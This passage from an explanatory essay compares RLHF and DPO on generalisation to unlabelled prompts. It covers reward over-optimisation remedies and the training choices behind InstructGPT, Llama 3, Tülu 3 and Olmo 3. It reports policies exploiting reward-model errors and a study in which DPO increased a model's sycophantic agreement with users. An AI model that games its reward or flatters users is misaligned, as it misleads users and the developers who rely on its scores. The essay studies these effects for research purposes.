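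The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the match doesn't show that DPO and PPO fail for the same reason.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the responses that the preference data leaves out. As the earlier three-response example showed, the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability those responses should receive. The researchers tested this explanation on a small artificial task in which a policy makes a series of three-way choices. The policy first learned to imitate three example sequences, then trained on a single preference pair. All three direct methods moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared in neither the examples nor the pair, although the amount varied between runs.

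An explicit reward model can also be wrong about unlabelled responses, but PPO can at least apply the KL penalty to the ones its policy produces. DPO's training includes no check on such responses.

These experiments can't show which approach degrades sooner, because the RLHF study measured gold scores on general instructions, while the DPO study measured win rates on summaries and used different models. Both used test prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. The objection therefore also applies to direct training and does not favour DPO on new prompts.

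### What the remedies do for new prompts

The standard remedy is a KL penalty, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it had the same effect as stopping training early. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score whether or not they were trained with the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A KL penalty also penalises all departures from the reference policy in the same way, whether or not the reward model is accurate there.

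*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which penalises the policy for producing text unlike the preference data. Its reward model has a second output that learns to predict the next token in that data. When the policy chooses a token that this output predicts has almost no chance of appearing there, the training code assigns that choice the lowest possible value. Other tokens keep their ordinary values, so the policy can move far from its starting point as long as its text resembles the preference data.

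One experiment compared BSPO with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a limit on the reward and two kinds of ensemble. The gold reward model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 0.8 to 2.7 billion. BSPO reached the highest gold score with every size of proxy, and its score did not decline, whereas the scores of most of the alternatives eventually did. It also continued to improve at KL divergences where policies with a KL penalty had already begun to decline.

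They also measured the proxy's accuracy on responses the policy produced during training, each paired with one from the starting model. The proxy agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only familiar tokens, and in 58.1% when they contained unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar text may not be the only reason for this difference, because responses with unfamiliar tokens became more common later in training, after PPO had been reinforcing responses that the proxy overrated.

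BSPO could hurt performance on new kinds of prompt. Good answers to them often need words that rarely or never appear in the preference data, and the method may penalise the policy for using those words. This would stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors but might also steer it away from the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that the reward model may not have learned any suitable response to an unfamiliar prompt, and they leave this problem for later work.

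*Ensembles.* Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. The two main versions use either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four reward models score one answer at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another at 0, 1, 4 and 5. The second has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but the first has the higher minimum.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), neither of these cautious versions showed any overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, they reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. At every penalty strength, the cautious ensembles did at least as well as a single reward model. Averaging the scores was less reliable and led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

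Ensembles take extra computation, although *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three scoring layers provides much of the benefit. This design could have a drawback, because ensemble members that share most of a network are likely to make the same mistakes.

Reward models trained as separate networks can still make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein et al. (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had different random seeds in pretraining, not just in fine-tuning. But even these ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation, because some errors were common to every member. If all the members have learned from the same labels that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a long, wrong answer to a new question.

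Eisenstein and colleagues also report that optimising a policy against one reward model may not improve its score under another trained on the same data. The labels evidently leave much of the reward function undetermined, so models trained on them can score the same answer differently. An ensemble can detect some of these differences on a new prompt, because measuring disagreement between its members requires no labels. The ensemble can then restrain the policy, but it can't show which answer is better.

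*Fresh labels.* New labels on the policy's current responses do supply that information. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate that covering a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained before each one, raises the gold score by βd log k compared with a single stage. With illustrative values of α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and d = 5, a single stage gives a gold score of 0.89, while two stages of 2.5 give 0.79 each, or 1.58 in total.

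They derived this gain rather than measuring it, assuming that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Online methods with new labels did well in the experiments described earlier, but those experiments did not test the formula.

Fresh labels are also the only one of these remedies that can teach a reward model about a new kind of prompt, but once a developer collects them, the prompts are no longer unlabelled. A few labels may still be enough to show when the policy has begun to get worse.

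### How far to optimise on a new kind of prompt

Over-optimisation limits how hard developers can optimise against a reward model, but it doesn't rule out gains from training on unlabelled prompts. In the experiments with gold models, the true score rose with moderate optimisation, then fell with further optimisation. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. Aouad and colleagues found gains from moderate optimisation on prompts that had no labels.

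However, the best amount of optimisation may be much smaller on a new kind of prompt. In the best-of-n example above, α was 1 and β was 0.25, so the gold score peaked at 1.00 with 147 candidates. Suppose that the reward model is less accurate on legal questions, so that α is only 0.5, and β is unchanged. The gold score then peaks at 0.25, with about six candidates. At 147 candidates, it is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25 × 2) = 0, so a developer who chose the best setting for familiar prompts would get no benefit on the legal ones. With 1,000 candidates, the answers would be worse than the original policy's.

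These values are invented because none of the studies above measured such a curve on a kind of prompt missing from the preference data. The reward model's scores keep rising past the peak, so a developer could find it only with independent judgments of the policy's answers to the new prompts.

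## What developers of deployed models do

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and one or two datasets. Technical reports on released models cover larger systems and more varied prompts. They describe what the developers chose and sometimes why, but the developers rarely vary one choice at a time, so the reports provide only indirect evidence on the three claims.

### Unlabelled prompts in InstructGPT

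OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO on unlabelled prompts a year before DPO appeared. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three sets of training prompts. For about 13,000 prompts, the model learned to imitate answers that people had written. For 33,207 prompts, people ranked between four and nine responses, which gave the reward model 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The last 31,144 prompts had no human labels, and OpenAI used PPO to train the policy on them with the reward model's scores.

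The claim about unlabelled prompts (B) describes this procedure, but here the unlabelled prompts were of the same kind as the labelled ones. All of them came from customers of OpenAI's API, as did 80% of the labelled prompts, and the two sets contained a similar mix of tasks. OpenAI also didn't compare this policy with one trained on the labelled prompts alone, so we can't tell what the extra prompts added.

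Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models generalised to new labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted the preferences of unfamiliar labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose rankings they had trained on. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models had little room to do better. The small drop shows that the models had not just learned the tastes of particular labellers, but the experiment did not test how they would rank answers to an unfamiliar kind of question.

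Other results in the paper are closer to a test of new prompts. Some customers had written prompts for the original GPT-3, usually not phrased as instructions. InstructGPT's lead over the baselines was about the same on these, though the larger models did slightly worse. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues informally compared these abilities with GPT-3's, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating the example answers, before the reward model was used.

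RLHF made the model worse on some tasks unlike the customers' prompts. It scored below GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing in updates that made ordinary pretraining text more probable. GPT-3 already had these skills, so the model forgot them rather than failing to carry a preference over to new prompts, though users asking for a translation would still have noticed the difference.

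### Why later developers chose DPO

Meta's Llama team chose DPO for models of up to 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). They describe reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale. They also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. None of these reasons is about how well either method generalises to new kinds of prompt.

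Meta also used a reward model to train Llama 3, however. In each of six rounds, it collected new human preferences and fitted a reward model to all the preference data so far. It then sampled 10 to 30 responses from the latest policy for each prompt used in annotation, and used the reward model to select the best one for supervised fine-tuning. Finally, it ran DPO, mostly on the newest preference pairs. The reward model therefore influenced the policy through the fine-tuning examples, and collecting new preferences each round kept the DPO pairs close to what the current policy would generate. The earlier tests of DPO on a fixed set of old pairs are weak evidence about this procedure.

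The Llama team filtered data using both reward model scores and grades that Llama 3 gave each example. The two often disagreed, and the team kept examples that scored highly on either. The team also added a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability. This counteracts the tendency of the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses to fall during training.

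The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, made a similar choice for its Tülu 3 models and published more of the comparison. The developers explain in *Tulu 3* (2024) that they used a version of DPO for its simplicity and speed. Their version divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so that long answers don't have an outsized effect. They first compared several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from the same early 8-billion-parameter model:

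| Method | Settings tried | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 55.7 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO had both the best and the worst score, and the developers tried three times as many settings for it as for PPO. Its scores varied by more than ten points across settings, while its best run beat PPO's best by 1.8 points. A developer who had tried only one or two settings for each method could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

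The developers later compared PPO with DPO, fitting a reward model to a set of preference pairs and running PPO on the prompts from those pairs. PPO scored slightly lower on average. It took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of processors), while DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many node-hours. The developers had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and write that PPO might well do better with more effort. Ivison and colleagues had found that PPO did better than DPO in a similar comparison.

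PPO used only the labelled prompts, so this compares the two methods fairly on the same data but does not test (B).

Benchmark scores are some evidence of how well a method generalises to new prompts, since benchmark questions differ from those in the preference data. If RLHF generalised far better, it should have scored higher on them. But the Tülu 3 developers picked their preference data to raise the average score on a set of development benchmarks, and wrote some of it specifically to improve IFEval. Good results on such benchmarks show how a method handles prompts its developers prepared for.

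### Labelling more prompts

The argument for training on unlabelled prompts depends on labels being scarce. They were scarce for OpenAI in 2022, when about 40 contractors did the labelling. When a language model does the judging, developers can pay to have the unlabelled prompts judged too. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt, and the developers turned the ratings into more than 270,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

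The Tülu 3 developers found that DPO performed better as they added preference pairs with new prompts. When they instead made more pairs from the same 64,000 prompts, by combining each prompt's four responses in more ways, 383,000 pairs worked about as well as 64,000. In another test, prompts that had not been used in supervised fine-tuning gave slightly better results than prompts that had.

Like a reward model, the judge has to assess responses to new prompts accurately. But a general-purpose language model was not trained on the developer's own preference pairs, so its accuracy may depend less on the kinds of prompt they contain. The choice of judge made little difference for Tülu 3, where average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3 with five different judges from OpenAI and Meta.

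### Rewards from a program

After DPO, the Tülu 3 developers used PPO, but without a learned reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer. The policy earned 10 points if the final number in its response to a maths problem matched the known answer, or if its response obeyed a checkable instruction, and zero otherwise. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, each with a known answer or a checking program.

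Such a program doesn't have to generalise, because it compares numbers equally well on every problem, provided that someone supplies the correct answer. A learned reward model needs no answer key, but it does have to generalise. Success with RLVR is therefore no evidence that learned rewards are accurate on new prompts, and neither are PPO's programming results in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. The prompts in RLVR are also labelled in the relevant sense, because the answer key is a label.

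For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, RLVR raised scores on the three benchmarks that the training prompts were meant to improve, by 3.3 and 1.7 points on the two maths benchmarks and by 1.3 on IFEval. Scores on the other nine fell by 0.2 points on average, so the policy gained little outside the areas that RLVR targeted.

The developers also tried adding a reward model's scores to the program's, but the results became noisier, and the program's rewards worked better alone. They ran this test on school mathematics, where the program could check answers exactly and a reward model had little to add. No such program exists for requests like a poem or career advice, so the test doesn't show whether a reward model would help there.

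The reward model did prove useful for initialising PPO's value model, which worked best when it started as a copy. PPO then trains the value model on the rewards that responses actually receive, which can correct its early errors. Ordinary RLHF does not correct the reward model in this way.

### Combining the methods in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used the same three stages (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR) for a later family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The family's "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers say that most other open projects to build such reasoning models used only some of the stages. OpenThoughts3 and s1 relied on supervised fine-tuning, while SmolLM3 added DPO but no reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3, RLVR brought larger gains after DPO than straight after supervised fine-tuning, which is a reason to combine DPO and RLVR.

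The developers published scores after each stage for the 32-billion-parameter model. Olmo 3.1 is the same model after a longer run of RLVR.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | After DPO | After RLVR (3.0) | After more RLVR (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
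| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved maths, programming and chat but slightly weakened precise instruction following. RLVR more than reversed that loss. DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, but the two rounds of RLVR erased the whole gain. This drop is much larger than the usual variation between runs on the benchmark, which the developers estimate at about 1.2 points. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's chat score rose slightly during RLVR, so RLVR doesn't always lower chat scores.

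These scores can't show which stage generalises best to new prompts. Each stage used different prompts and a different training signal, and the later ones started from a better model. RLVR's large gains on IFBench, for example, might have been smaller if the model hadn't been trained with DPO first.

An outside study of Olmo 3 offers evidence that DPO affects how a model responds to prompts unlike those in its training pairs, though the effect was unwelcome. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models agree with users merely to please them. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. The study traces this increase to preference data that was neutral on sycophancy. If that is right, the model learned a general habit from pairs that were about other things.

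In the two main parts of the DPO data, half of the pairs had a preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and a rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged the other half. Training on only the judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the large-and-small pairs, although the loss was the same.

### How data and budgets affect the choice

Differences like this make it hard to compare methods across developers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. Improving them while keeping the rejected responses fixed consistently improved DPO's performance. Changing only the quality of the rejected responses had little effect.

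When the Tülu 3 developers replaced UltraFeedback with their own mix of preference data, DPO scores rose by 1.8 points on their 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter one. The 1.8-point gain equals the gap between the best PPO and DPO runs in their comparison of methods. If one developer uses DPO with excellent pairs and another uses PPO with mediocre ones, the difference between their models may therefore be due to the data rather than the reward model.

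The Olmo 3 developers disagree with Pan and colleagues, arguing that the quality gap between the two responses in a pair matters more than how good either one is. They found that training their model to imitate more of Qwen3-32B's answers made it worse, but that the same answers helped when paired with much worse ones.

A formula that Pan and colleagues derive shows how this could happen. Write π_w for the distribution of preferred responses and π_l for the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

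π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model's answers and the preferred responses are both correct 60% of the time, β is 1, and all correct answers count as one response and all wrong answers as another. If the rejected responses are correct 20% of the time, the weight of a correct answer is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.8 and that of a wrong one is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2. The trained policy is then correct 90% of the time, even though the preferred responses were no better than the starting model's own. If the rejected responses were also correct 60% of the time, the trained policy would stay at 60%. So the quality of rejected responses can matter a lot in principle, although it mattered little in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

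They also present a theorem that a DPO training step doesn't change the probability of a good response that the preference data could never contain. This could hold only for the kind of lookup table described earlier. If it held for real networks, DPO couldn't generalise at all, but the results for Olmo 3 show how far DPO's effects can spread in one.

Budgets also influence the choice. The Tülu 3 developers cite limited resources as a reason for preferring DPO. The Olmo 3 developers stopped their longer RLVR run for lack of compute while the model was still improving. A company that can afford 14 times the computation for a small gain might reasonably choose PPO, but that choice would also be weak evidence about generalisation.

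Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the same laboratory, so their agreement on DPO is weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish their training methods in this much detail. They may have run a comparison that would answer the question without publishing the result.
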